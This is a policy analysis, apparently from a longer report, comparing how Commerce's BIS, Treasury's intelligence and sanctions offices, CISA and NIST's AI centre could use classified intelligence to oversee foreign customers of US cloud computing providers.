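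Chung warns that companies may tell BIS less if they suspect that it passes their commercial secrets to spy agencies. BIS relies on companies to report suspicious buyers and their own mistakes, so closer ties to the IC could reduce the information it receives. Chung suggests keeping companies' compliance reports away from the staff who work with intelligence. That might reassure companies, but a cloud overseer would have to make an exception whenever it wanted to check a customer's name against classified intelligence.

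### The duty to promote trade

Even a well-informed BIS might decide not to act. The Commerce Department has to help American companies sell abroad while BIS restricts some of the same sales. BIS lists a statute for activities that "foster, promote, and develop" foreign and domestic commerce among its legal authorities.

Chung thinks this conflict explains why broader restrictions often stall, even when BIS and the intelligence agencies favour them. Officials on the trade side of the department worry about lost sales, and he cites reports that this was part of why the government let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. He hopes better intelligence would ease the conflict by letting BIS restrict only companies with proven military ties. That could work when officials are unsure about a buyer, but it would help much less when they know who the buyer is and want the sale anyway.

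BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule, its ownership test for exports. The bureau can often learn from company registers and commercial databases which companies the listed parties own, and it can still list those companies one by one. More classified reports would not end the suspension.

BIS has punished companies despite its duty to promote trade. Kessler reports that its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and he lists a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, among recent cases. A fine for a past violation is easier to reconcile with promoting trade than a ban on future sales, because the company can keep its lawful foreign customers. A cloud overseer would more often face the harder decision of telling an American provider to turn away a customer who pays on time and may have broken no law, possibly on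 evidence the provider cannot see.

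## How do Treasury's intelligence, sanctions and financial-crime offices work together?

Treasury's intelligence analysts and enforcers report to the same official, unlike those at BIS. OIA, the department's member of the intelligence community (IC), serves the sanctions office, OFAC, and the financial-crime bureau, FinCEN. If Treasury oversaw cloud providers, a classified report on the Singapore trading company could in theory reach someone with the power to cut the company off without leaving the department.

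### Three offices under one under secretary

Congress created OIA in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2004. A year later it placed OIA, OFAC, FinCEN and two smaller offices under a single under secretary, according to a 2018 report by Treasury's Office of Inspector General (OIG), *Audit of the Office of Intelligence and Analysis' Authorities and Actions*. Together they form the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, which has over 1,000 staff, according to Treasury.

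Congress also told OIA to make sure that OFAC and FinCEN get the intelligence they need. No office in Commerce has that duty towards BIS. But OIA may collect information only openly or from public sources, so it could not have intercepted the military institute's message. It would have had to find the message among other agencies' reports and recognise that Treasury could use it.

The government's profile, *Dept. of Treasury Office of Intelligence & Analysis*, describes the office's main products as all-source assessments of networks that Treasury might act against. This focus is useful because an analyst at another agency might study the institute's missiles without looking closely at who pays its suppliers.

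Demand for OIA's intelligence appears to have grown faster than its staff. The office grew from 45 staff in fiscal 2005 to 135 in fiscal 2008, while GAO's *Combating Illicit Financing* (2009) reports that requests for its intelligence rose by more than 500% between 2006 and 2008.

### Who can get onto the classified networks

The Treasury Foreign Intelligence Network carries top-secret material, and officials use it to track the effects of sanctions. In 2014 auditors found that up to 29% of the Treasury devices connected to it did not meet federal security standards, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. Treasury's intelligence network vulnerable to hack*. They did not report any break-ins. Treasury later received about $11.1 million for a project that OpenOMB's *Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence* lists as "Treasury Secure Cloud National Intelligence Sharing".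 Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (OIA) expected to finish moving its systems to a secure cloud service by March 2025.

To search other agencies' classified holdings directly, a Treasury employee needs a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented material, an account on the department's secure network and a digital certificate. OIA issues the certificates. The employee's manager must explain in writing why the job requires one, and getting one takes about two weeks if everything is in order.

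Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Office of Intelligence and Analysis' Management* (2017) reports that the certificates of 25 FinCEN employees expired in May and June 2017, around the time of terrorist attacks in Manchester and London. OIA had warned its own staff about the expiry dates but sent most FinCEN staff no reminder. It had two people handling certificates alongside other duties, and only one computer for the work.

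FinCEN made mistakes too. It asked for new certificates for 78 employees, then reviewed the list and found that 44 of them did not need one. By late September, about five months after FinCEN sent most of the names, OIA had approved 14 of the remaining 34 and was waiting for FinCEN to justify another 15.

The auditors called the relationship between the offices "strained". An OIA official complained that FinCEN rarely consulted OIA and often did not tell it what intelligence FinCEN needed. FinCEN officials thought they should be able to do their own intelligence research. According to BuzzFeed News' *Audit Of Access To Classified Network Is A "Cover Up"*, some of them also accused OIA of locking them out in retaliation for questioning the legality of a proposed transfer. The auditors found no mass revocation of access.

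The damage seems to have been small. FinCEN answered police requests about the London and Manchester attacks through an employee whose certificate still worked, and it helped OFAC with a White House request on Venezuela although its specialists had no certificates. Treasury accepted the auditors' recommendations and began writing formal procedures. The episode is nine years old, but it shows that two offices under the same under secretary can disagree for months about who may see which information. Like FinCEN, a new cloud office at Treasury would probably have to apply to OIA for access and explain a type of work that OIA had never supported.

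No official audit has established how well OIA serves the other offices overall. The inspector general began one in 2016 but closed it in 2019 without the final report meant to answer the question. According to Treasury OIG's *Termination Memorandum* (2019), the auditors planned four narrower audits instead, including one on how OIA coordinates with the rest of the intelligence community.

### From a lead to a sanction

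OFAC runs more than 30 sanctions programmes, each with its own legal criteria. U.S. Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (2026) outlines how a foreign company ends up on the main sanctions list. The process would probably look like this for the Singapore trading company.

A group inside OFAC would first choose the company as a target under a particular sanctions programme. The lead could come from police, a foreign government, a news article or OIA, whose analysis helps OFAC decide which targets to pursue. Officials would have to show that the company meets that programme's criteria, and being a front for a foreign institute may not be enough. OFAC has sanctions for people who help spread weapons of mass destruction. If the airflow calculations were for a missile that could carry such weapons, those sanctions might apply, although Commerce's special measures would not.

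OFAC's investigators would then search company filings, commercial databases, news reports, police records and intelligence for evidence that the company meets the legal test and for details they can publish, such as addresses and registration numbers. They need both, and might have to get them from different sources, such as an intercepted message for the evidence and a company register for the details.

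The investigators put their findings into an evidence file. OFAC's main case system, OASIS, holds only unclassified casework, so the intercepted message would have to stay elsewhere. The U.S. Treasury's fiscal 2024 *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* still listed classified case management as a future project. BIS has a similar problem, with reports spread over several systems. Treasury has not solved it by having its intelligence, sanctions and financial-crime offices in one department.

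Lawyers review the file, and other departments can object. On terrorism cases, Treasury consults the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments. State may warn that a sanction would damage relations with a country and suggest another approach. The National Security Council settles disagreements. State officials told GAO that this process generally worked well. A case involving a cloud customer in Singapore would raise the same diplomatic questions, and a deadline measured in weeks might pass while officials discussed them.

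Finally, OFAC publishes the name and identifying details. OIA helps OFAC declassify intelligence for the public announcement. Americans must then freeze any of the company's property they hold, and generally may not do business with it. These duties apply to cloud providers as well as banks, so after one listing, every American provider that recognised the name would close the company's accounts. OFAC's search tool also finds approximate spellings, which helps with transliterated names but produces more false matches. The company can ask OFAC to remove it from the list, or challenge the decision in court.

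Treasury has a lot of practice at imposing and enforcing sanctions. It designated, or helped to designate, more than 1,900 people and organisations in fiscal years 2004 to 2008. Over roughly the same period, OFAC imposed more than 1,500 civil penalties for sanctions violations, totalling nearly $15 million. The average penalty was only about $10,000, partly because many early cases concerned travel to Cuba, but OFAC had staff who were used to investigating and fining companies and individuals.

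### The Funnull case

OFAC has already used this process against a company that bought cloud services for criminals. BleepingComputer reported that Funnull Technology, based in the Philippines, bought internet addresses in bulk from cloud providers and sold them to people who ran fake investment websites. On 29 May 2025 OFAC sanctioned Funnull and its Chinese administrator, Liu Lizhi. Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, linked the company to more than $200 million in losses reported by American victims.

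Much of the case was public before OFAC acted. In 2024, the security company Silent Push exposed a network of websites running through Funnull, according to its own account in *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN, FBI Issues Advisory Warning*. Silent Push sells threat research, so it has a reason to advertise its part in the case, but in January 2025, about four months before the sanctions, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) also described how Funnull helped criminals route traffic through American cloud providers.

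The government also had its own information. On the day of the sanctions, the FBI published a technical advisory covering activity from October 2023 to April 2025. Victims' complaints connected Funnull to most of the virtual-currency investment scam websites reported to the FBI, according to Security Affairs' *US Treasury sanctioned the firm Funnull Technology as major cyber scam facilitator*.

OFAC alleged that Liu had spreadsheets and other documents about Funnull's employees, their performance and their tasks, which included assigning domain names to criminals. This suggests a source inside the company, because an outsider could not learn these details by watching internet traffic. The documents might have come from a police search, an informant, a foreign government or an intelligence agency. The source is not clear from OFAC's public account, so we cannot tell from this case whether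 classified intelligence was necessary.

The Funnull case does show that OFAC can build a public accusation against a customer of cloud providers and publish details that other companies can search for. *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Funnull Technology Over Crypto Investment Scams* (Moen, 2025) reports that the listing included two cryptocurrency addresses. But Funnull was fairly easy to find, because it supported hundreds of thousands of websites that anyone could visit and its customers' victims complained to the police. The Singapore trading company runs calculations for one institute and has no victims to report it, so open research good enough to expose Funnull might never uncover it.

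### What banks can reveal about a cloud customer

FinCEN administers the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to keep records and to report cash transactions over $10,000 and transactions that they suspect may involve a crime. FedScoop reports that banks and other businesses file about 88,000 records a day. FinCEN makes these records available to police forces, regulators and OIA.

OIA analysts search this database by name or subject. They ran 964 searches in the first three months of 2017 and opened or downloaded a report after slightly under half of them. When they need more information, they ask FinCEN rather than the banks, 13 analysts told the inspector general's staff, according to BuzzFeed News. An overseer at Treasury could therefore combine secret reports with bank reports.

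In the case of the Singapore company, the most useful report would be about the Hong Kong company that pays its bills. A bank might have noticed that the Hong Kong company had no obvious business of its own, or that it also paid the institute's equipment suppliers. The bank might also have noticed that the payments were unusually large for a dealer in industrial parts. At $2 an hour each, renting a thousand processors around the clock would cost about $1.4 million a month.

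A bank that handles a customer's payment to a cloud provider cannot tell whether the customer used the processors to train an AI model or design a missile. It also may not know how many processors the customer used, because a cloud bill can also cover storage and software. If a reseller pays one large bill for a hundred customers, the payment does not identify any of them. In many cases the bank would have no reason to file a report, since companies routinely pay cloud providers.

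When a payment doesn't go through an American bank, FinCEN can ask its counterparts abroad for help. It answered more than 1,000 requests from them in fiscal 2008. Singapore's financial intelligence office might know who owns the trading company's account, but Hong Kong's might be less willing to help with a case against a Chinese military institute.

The government itself also created gaps in the bank reports. FinCEN issued guidance so that banks would not have to file duplicate reports with FinCEN and OFAC. As a result, people who used FinCEN's data did not have access to all of it, according to Treasury OIG's *Financial institutions used FinCEN guidance designed to avoid duplicate filing of reports* (2017).

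FinCEN can also send banks a list of suspects' names and ask whether they have matching accounts or transactions, under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law of 2001. Banks generally have two weeks to search accounts from the past 12 months and transactions from the past six. They report any match, and investigators then need a subpoena or another legal order to get the records. FinCEN can make these requests only with credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering. Renting processors is neither, so investigators would first need to connect the trading company's payments to some other crime.

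### How much of this would work for cloud computing?

The account search may be the most valuable tool Treasury could adapt. In the five-factor model, many secret reports are wasted because nobody can match them to an account. The overseer would match more of these reports if it could send a name to every American cloud provider and require an answer within two weeks. It would have to trust thousands of employees with the names, but FinCEN has long run such a system with banks.

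FinCEN has also used a power that closely resembles the special measures in the 2021 cloud order. It can find that a foreign bank or country is a "primary money laundering concern" and then require American banks to keep extra records or close certain accounts. Officials who have written those findings would know what evidence a similar finding about a cloud reseller requires. But GAO reported in 2009 that the State and Justice departments had complained about how Treasury consulted them on these cases.

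The Bank Secrecy Act covers financial institutions, so Treasury could not simply apply its banking powers to cloud providers. In 2026 OFAC and FinCEN were writing rules to bring issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency) under the act, but Congress had first passed a law on stablecoins. A president could use emergency powers to put Treasury in charge of the customer checks in the 2021 order, though suspicious-activity reports and account searches modelled on section 314(a) might need new legislation. FinCEN leaves most routine bank examinations to the banking regulators. Cloud providers have no equivalent regulator, so Treasury would have to hire or borrow inspectors.

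Those inspectors would need to understand processors, workloads and data centres, and Treasury has little experience with any of them. Treasury helped write the November 2026 rule on remote access, but writing a rule with other departments is different from judging whether a customer's unusual workload has an innocent explanation. OFAC could probably learn to investigate cloud customers, since it has learned to investigate shipping companies and cryptocurrency, but this would take time.

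OIA may give cloud compute customers low priority. Its fiscal 2024 budget request listed AI among the subjects of its strategic analysis, but the money was for security staff and for tracking digital assets, which Treasury described as the higher priority. Another request was for economic analysis and for studying how foreign spy services pay the people they recruit. An OIA analyst might reasonably rank a report about rented processors below one about Iranian oil payments.

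Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025) calls OIA "a relatively small IC element" whose advantage is its access to financial data. In the period the auditors examined, the office had no AI tools of its own and lacked staff trained in AI. An analyst can understand who rents chips without using AI, but the finding suggests that OIA had few people who could explain a training run to OFAC. The auditors also describe OIA's work as "high-level, strategic intelligence for policymakers", while a cloud overseer would need more detailed intelligence, such as a warning about one company's director.

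IC membership may also give OIA less influence than it suggests. A 2022 law required the Director of National Intelligence to consult or coordinate with intelligence offices on 16 matters related to AI and other new technology, but OIA staff told the auditors that this had happened on only two. Other offices may have had the same experience, because the Director had not yet issued some of the required guidance. Even so, a small office will probably find it harder than the CIA to persuade collectors to look for front companies that rent processors.

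Treasury would face pressure to avoid economic disruption, much as BIS faces pressure to protect trade. Freezing all of a company's property is a much heavier penalty than a licence requirement, and doing this to a large Chinese technology company could disrupt banks and suppliers around the world. In its fiscal 2024 budget request, Treasury sought $2.7 million for a unit to estimate such side effects, saying its existing economists faced "unsustainable demands". OFAC could use its full powers against a small front company with little concern about side effects, but the largest renters of computing power would be the hardest to sanction.

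Routine paperwork could also take staff time away from investigations. OFAC handled more than 200,000 licensing actions between 2005 and 2008, over 95% of them related to Cuba, because the law required it to process every application. Officials called this a burden at a time when Iran and North Korea were supposed to be priorities. If Treasury took over the 2024 cloud scheme without more staff, analysts assigned to find front companies might spend much of their time reviewing exemption requests and annual certifications.

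Privacy rules could slow OIA when a foreign government uses an American shell company. Intelligence offices must follow special procedures for information about "US persons", a term that includes companies incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls them. The Delaware company whose listed owner is an American nominee would look like a US person until someone proved that the institute controlled it. OIA can still examine information on such a company for a legitimate intelligence purpose. But in 2018 the inspector general found that the Attorney General had not yet approved OIA's procedures for doing so, ten years after Treasury began drafting them. OIA was acting lawfully under general rules, but its analysts would need clear instructions before they searched thousands of cloud customers' names.

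## What classified information do CISA and NIST get, and what can they do with it?

CISA and NIST know far more about computers than Treasury does, and both work with classified information. CISA mostly handles classified information about cyberattacks, while NIST's is mostly about what AI models can do. The Singapore trading company hasn't carried out a cyberattack or released an AI model, so an analyst with a classified report on its director would have no obvious reason to send it to either agency.

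### How intelligence reaches CISA

Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, a member of the intelligence community (IC), can look through other agencies' classified reports and pass on those CISA needs. As at Treasury, an analyst in one office has to judge what would interest another. Nobody at Homeland Security would have much reason to send CISA an intercepted message about who rents processors unless CISA became the overseer.

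The National Security Agency (NSA) provides technical information. For example, an NSA analyst watching a foreign hacking group might learn which servers it uses, and CISA could then warn the group's likely victims. Homeland Security received reports on cyber threats from the NSA and the Defense and Energy departments in 2023 and 2024, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of six departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

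The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, part of ODNI, combines secret reporting on cyber threats with information from security companies. It also helps decide what the intelligence agencies collect on these threats and where they spend money, according to ODNI's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center*. CISA staff already work with the centre, so CISA would know whom to ask for more reporting on cloud customers if it became the overseer. In the five-factor model, that could raise c, the share of hidden customers that the IC knows about. But the centre focuses on cyberattacks, so it might decline to look for a company that only models missiles.

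The centre may also offer less than it used to. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to cut her office's staff by more than 40% and scale back several of its centres, including this one. ODNI was still advertising the centre's briefings in April 2026, but it is unclear how many people work there now.

CISA has also shrunk, from about 3,300 employees at the start of 2025 to roughly two-thirds of that by the end of the year. It is unclear how many of those it lost have since been replaced. CISA would struggle to take on the 2024 cloud scheme, which covered up to 2,000 providers, without a large increase in its budget.

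### What CISA passes on

CISA mostly shares indicators, which are technical signs of an attack. An indicator might be the internet address of a hostile server, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or a method of getting past a login page. CISA also shares defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks a hostile server's address.

Cleared operators of critical infrastructure can attend monthly briefings that the integration centre runs with CISA and Homeland Security's intelligence office. They watch by secure video from fusion centres, the state and local offices where police and federal officials share intelligence. The briefers use Secret-level intelligence to explain recent public alerts and help operators decide which threats to deal with first. A cleared employee of a cloud provider could probably attend, since the government counts information technology as critical infrastructure,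 but a briefing for many companies is a poor way to warn a provider about a particular customer.

CISA used to let companies benefit from classified indicators without seeing them. Its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program gave the indicators to a few approved security firms with cleared staff, and those firms used them to filter other companies' internet traffic. A second system, EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, did similar work for civilian federal agencies. A cloud overseer could similarly have a cleared team at each large provider compare classified internet addresses with customer accounts.

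CISA shut down both systems in December 2023 and shared no classified indicators in 2024. According to IC OIG, it had concluded that the likely successes did not justify the technology and staff time the systems required. It is unclear how many attacks the systems had stopped, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. The judgement also concerned network defence, where an indicator can become useless as soon as the attacker moves to another server. A secret report on who owns a customer would probably stay useful for longer. Still, CISA might hesitate to build a similar system for cloud accounts.

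Several agencies told the inspectors general about practical problems with classified indicators. Commerce and Justice had no way to move them from classified computers to the unclassified systems that needed protection. Treasury complained that other agencies' information was usually classified, and that the declassified versions often came without context. Its security operations centre reported that CISA's information arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

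The inspectors general nevertheless judged that sharing had improved over the two years, and that Homeland Security shared information promptly with other agencies. Treasury's complaint doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a report that CISA passes on within hours could still arrive late if another agency took two months to release it.

### The automatic exchange and the law behind it

CISA's main unclassified channel is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which agencies and companies automatically exchange cyber threat indicators. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives yearly figures for the service.

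| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 18 | 87 |

The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, while the number of indicators depended on one or two large contributors. The number of indicators fell sharply in 2022 because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million left. It recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity platform joined in March and added more than 4 million to each of the two main collections, one for federal agencies and one for everybody. The platform supplied 83% of the federal collection and 89% of the public one. If it sent the same indicators to both, the 2024 total includes millions of duplicates.

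The figures don't measure how useful the indicators were. The inspector general's staff asked 135 participants for their views, but only 10 replied, all of them private companies. Those the auditors interviewed found the service useful, but the list of participants would not have included companies that had left because they were disappointed.

The service costs about $1 million a month to run. CISA told the inspector general that it had no immediate plans to close the service, and it has started work on a broader system that would combine the exchange with commercial sources.

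The exchange depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share cyber threat information in the approved way. People often call the law "CISA 2015", but it is older than the agency CISA and separate from it. Congress wrote the law to expire on 30 September 2025 and has since kept it going with short extensions, although it has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026.

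Business groups want a much longer extension. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 associations asked Congress in November to keep that provision. The Senate's version of the bill has been stuck since July, when a vote to begin debate failed. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

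If the 2015 act lapsed again, it would still protect what companies had already shared, but they would have less reason to share anything new. A duty to verify customers would be more reliable because providers would have to comply whether or not they felt safe from lawsuits. Congress or the President would have to create that duty separately, since the act makes all sharing by companies voluntary.

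The act would also be a poor basis for screening customers. Before a company shares an indicator, it must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. It might be able to share the name of an account holder who launched an attack, but not the name of the Singapore company's director, who has attacked nobody. The act also generally bars the government from using what a company shares to regulate that company's lawful activities, so if CISA were the overseer, it could not use the shared information as evidence against careless cloud providers.

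### From an internet address to a customer

Suppose the NSA learns that hackers broke into a power company from a rented server in Virginia. CISA shares the server's IP address with the cloud provider, which can look up which customer was using it and close the account the same day. The provider doesn't need any classified information about the customer to do this.

But the account may be in the name of a Delaware shell company. The provider now knows that this customer took part in an attack, but it doesn't know who ordered it, and the same people can open another account under a different name. To stop them, the overseer would need to know who owns or controls the shell company. It can't learn that from an address, but it might from an intelligence report that names the hacking group.

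The match is harder because providers often give an address to a new customer as soon as the old one leaves. If the hackers rented the server for three days and the indicator arrives four weeks later, an innocent business may be using the address by then. The provider needs the time of the attack and a record of who held the address at that time. Commerce told the inspectors general that many indicators from the exchange came without enough context to tell whether they were still relevant. An overseer could help, without needing a security clearance, by requiring providers to keep records of who held each address and when.

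Indicators may also be more useful for stopping an attack than for proving who was responsible. Senior prosecutors who reviewed computer intrusion cases generally could not remember one in which information shared under the 2015 act served as evidence. The Justice Department doesn't track how often this happens, and an indicator might still have led investigators to evidence usable in court. But the overseer would have a similar problem if it had to publish its reasons for restricting a customer.

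CISA could receive every indicator the government has and still treat the Singapore company as an ordinary customer, because the company's processors send no malicious traffic and its internet address appears in no victim's records. In the starting case of the five-factor model, public lists missed 80 adversary-linked customers. If 30 of those never attacked anyone, indicators could help find at most 50. The other 30 might include the largest users of computing power.

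CISA's sources are therefore a better fit for the 2021 cloud order, which concerned foreign hackers using American servers, than for the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

### What CISA could order

When CISA has a serious warning, it can issue a binding directive requiring civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw, change a setting or stop using a product. In 2017, before CISA existed in its present form, the Department of Homeland Security used this power to make agencies remove software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, but it could not give private companies the same order.

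A directive therefore can't force a cloud provider to close an account. CISA could tell agencies to stop using a provider that ignored warnings about its customers, and a provider with large government contracts would take that seriously. But this would be a strange way to deal with a single customer, because the agencies would bear much of the cost of switching providers. It would also have no effect on a provider that didn't sell to the government.

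Since 2021 CISA has also been able to subpoena companies, such as internet providers, to find out who owns a vulnerable device. This is fairly close to asking a cloud provider who rents a server. But CISA may use this power only to find and warn the owners of vulnerable systems connected with critical infrastructure. A president who made CISA the overseer under emergency powers could give it wider authority to demand customer records and impose penalties, but CISA would have to hire people who know how to use that authority.

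CISA might also lose some of the goodwill it now relies on. According to the Justice Department, some companies believe that cooperating with law enforcement could bring them trouble with regulators. A cloud provider that reported an attack to CISA would reasonably wonder whether the agency would later fine it for failing to verify the attacker's identity. CISA could put the two jobs in separate offices, but the more strictly it separated them, the less its knowledge of attacks would help the people screening customers.

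### What NIST's AI centre sees

NIST does its classified work on AI mainly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by late November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change probably follows from an executive order of 29 September that directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Space.com describes the order in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. Most published accounts of the centre's work use the name CAISI.

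The centre's best link to the intelligence agencies is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it has chaired since November 2024. The first members included the NSA, CISA, the Defense Department's AI office, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

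The members develop tests for advanced AI models and run some of those tests together. They look for abilities that could threaten national security, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a chemical weapon. Some of this work has to be secret, because a good test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may contain facts about how to build one. A NIST employee might therefore need a high clearance for this work without ever seeing reports about front companies.

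CAISI also gives information to the security agencies. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March that one of the taskforce's goals was to give test results to national security officials to use in their own work. NIST did not list reports on foreign buyers of computing power among the things CAISI receives in return. NSA staff could mention such a report to a colleague on the taskforce only if the colleague had a need to know, and testing a model does not usually require knowing a cloud customer's name.

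In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often remove a model's safeguards before handing it over, so that testers can see what it can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies.

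CAISI's formal role is narrower. It leads "unclassified evaluations" of risks to national security and coordinates with the Defense Department, the IC and others on further tests, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An agency such as the NSA would therefore probably lead the most secret tests, with CAISI contributing its methods and contacts at the companies.

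Two of those companies, Google and Microsoft, are also among the largest cloud providers, so CAISI might find it easier than most agencies to get a quick answer from them about an unusual workload. But their agreements with CAISI cover model testing, and they might object if its staff asked for customers' names. The agreements are voluntary, so a company that disliked the questions could stop cooperating on the tests.

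### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in CAISI. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A week earlier, an executive order had directed Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

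The instruction does not appear to be public, and accounts of it rest largely on the Journal's unnamed sources. Senator Ted Budd responded to these accounts by writing to Cairncross and the President's science adviser on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported a larger role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI keep working and, where possible, publish. He argued that CAISI's reports had shown American businesses the security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

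In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger centre. In May the Commerce Department took a section about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation.

The halt did not stop all publication for long. On 17 July NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model from another Chinese developer. The White House may have lifted the halt by then, or the halt may have applied only to American models. It is unclear whether CAISI has published any new assessments of American models since June.

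Even the reports on Chinese models may have become less complete. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on content manipulation in these models. He warned that this left the government less able to judge the models' safety.

CAISI could presumably still give its results to other officials, so the halt would have done little direct damage to an overseer inside the government. Cloud providers would lose more, because they need to know which kinds of AI training are worth reporting and learn little from secret evaluations. The episode also suggests that CAISI would currently be a weak overseer, since it has no power to punish companies and the White House was apparently able to silence it with an instruction.

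### Judging whether a workload is dangerous

CAISI's knowledge could still help an overseer decide which customers deserve attention. A provider that notices heavy processor use may not know what the customer could achieve with it. People who test AI models are well placed to explain this to the provider.

Suppose the Singapore company's thousand processors are Nvidia H100s training an AI model, each running at 40% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Together they perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ in six weeks. The revoked 2023 executive order on AI set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a large model. At that rate, the company would need about eight years to reach it.

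The threshold would therefore miss this customer, although that might be the right result. A general model trained on 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations would be much weaker than the best American ones. But a smaller model built for one purpose, such as finding flaws in a particular kind of software, could be dangerous with far less computing power. Developers also keep getting better models from the same number of operations, so any fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. CAISI could compare the abilities of models of different sizes and advise the overseer when to lower the threshold or replace it. Some of those comparisons might be classified, but the overseer could publish the new threshold without releasing them.

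CAISI's tests of Chinese models could help the overseer set priorities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help because the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If a little-known Chinese developer suddenly released a model this good, the overseer might want to find out where the developer had rented its processors, which would require cloud providers' records or intelligence.

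An overseer would also need to recognise ordinary AI work. Thousands of companies train models to recommend films or read medical scans, and from the outside their workloads can look much like a weapons laboratory's. An expert might notice differences in how the processors communicate or how long each job runs, and could write better questions for the provider to ask the customer. If the answers left doubt, the overseer might need a legal order to see the customer's files, since CAISI cannot test a model it doesn't have.

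NIST could also help with checking customers' identities. Its federal guidelines on digital identity set out several levels of proof that people are who they claim to be. An overseer could require a stricter level for customers who rent thousands of processors than for those who rent one. That would make false papers harder to use, although the Singapore company's director would still pass with his genuine passport.

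CAISI could help less with the trading company's actual work in the example, which is modelling airflow over a missile. That calculation involves no AI model, so CAISI has nothing to test. Engineers at the Defense Department or a national laboratory would judge it better. Some of their colleagues sit on the TRAINS taskforce, but an overseer could just as well ask their departments directly.

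## How can an agency act on a secret warning without disclosing it?

Suppose the overseer has obtained the intercepted message in which an official at the institute tells the Singapore company's director what to rent. The person at the cloud provider who has to close the account usually has no clearance. If the company sues, a judge will want to know why the government acted. The overseer has to persuade both without revealing to the institute that an American agency reads its messages. Persuading the judge is easier, because Congress has passed laws that let judges see secret evidence in private. The rules for warning a provider are much less developed.

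### Ways to warn a provider

The provider needs a name and some reason to take it seriously, but it does not need to see the message. The trading company's name is in Singapore's company register, so the secret is how the government learned of the company's link to the institute. Acting on the name can still expose that secret. If only the director and one official knew about the arrangement, closing the account would suggest to both of them that someone had talked or was reading their messages.

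BIS and OFAC can publish listings that companies must obey, a power CISA and NIST lack. A public listing reaches every provider at once, but the institute can read it the same day. Preparing one can take months, partly because officials need grounds they can publish.

BIS can instead send a private letter to a single supplier. It does not have to give its reasons, and it can send the letter as soon as officials agree on the text. The customer may learn nothing until the provider asks unusual questions or stops the service. But the letter can still become public. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 and told investors within a week that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. A provider could more easily keep quiet about a letter concerning one small customer. BIS can use these letters only where the export rules apply.

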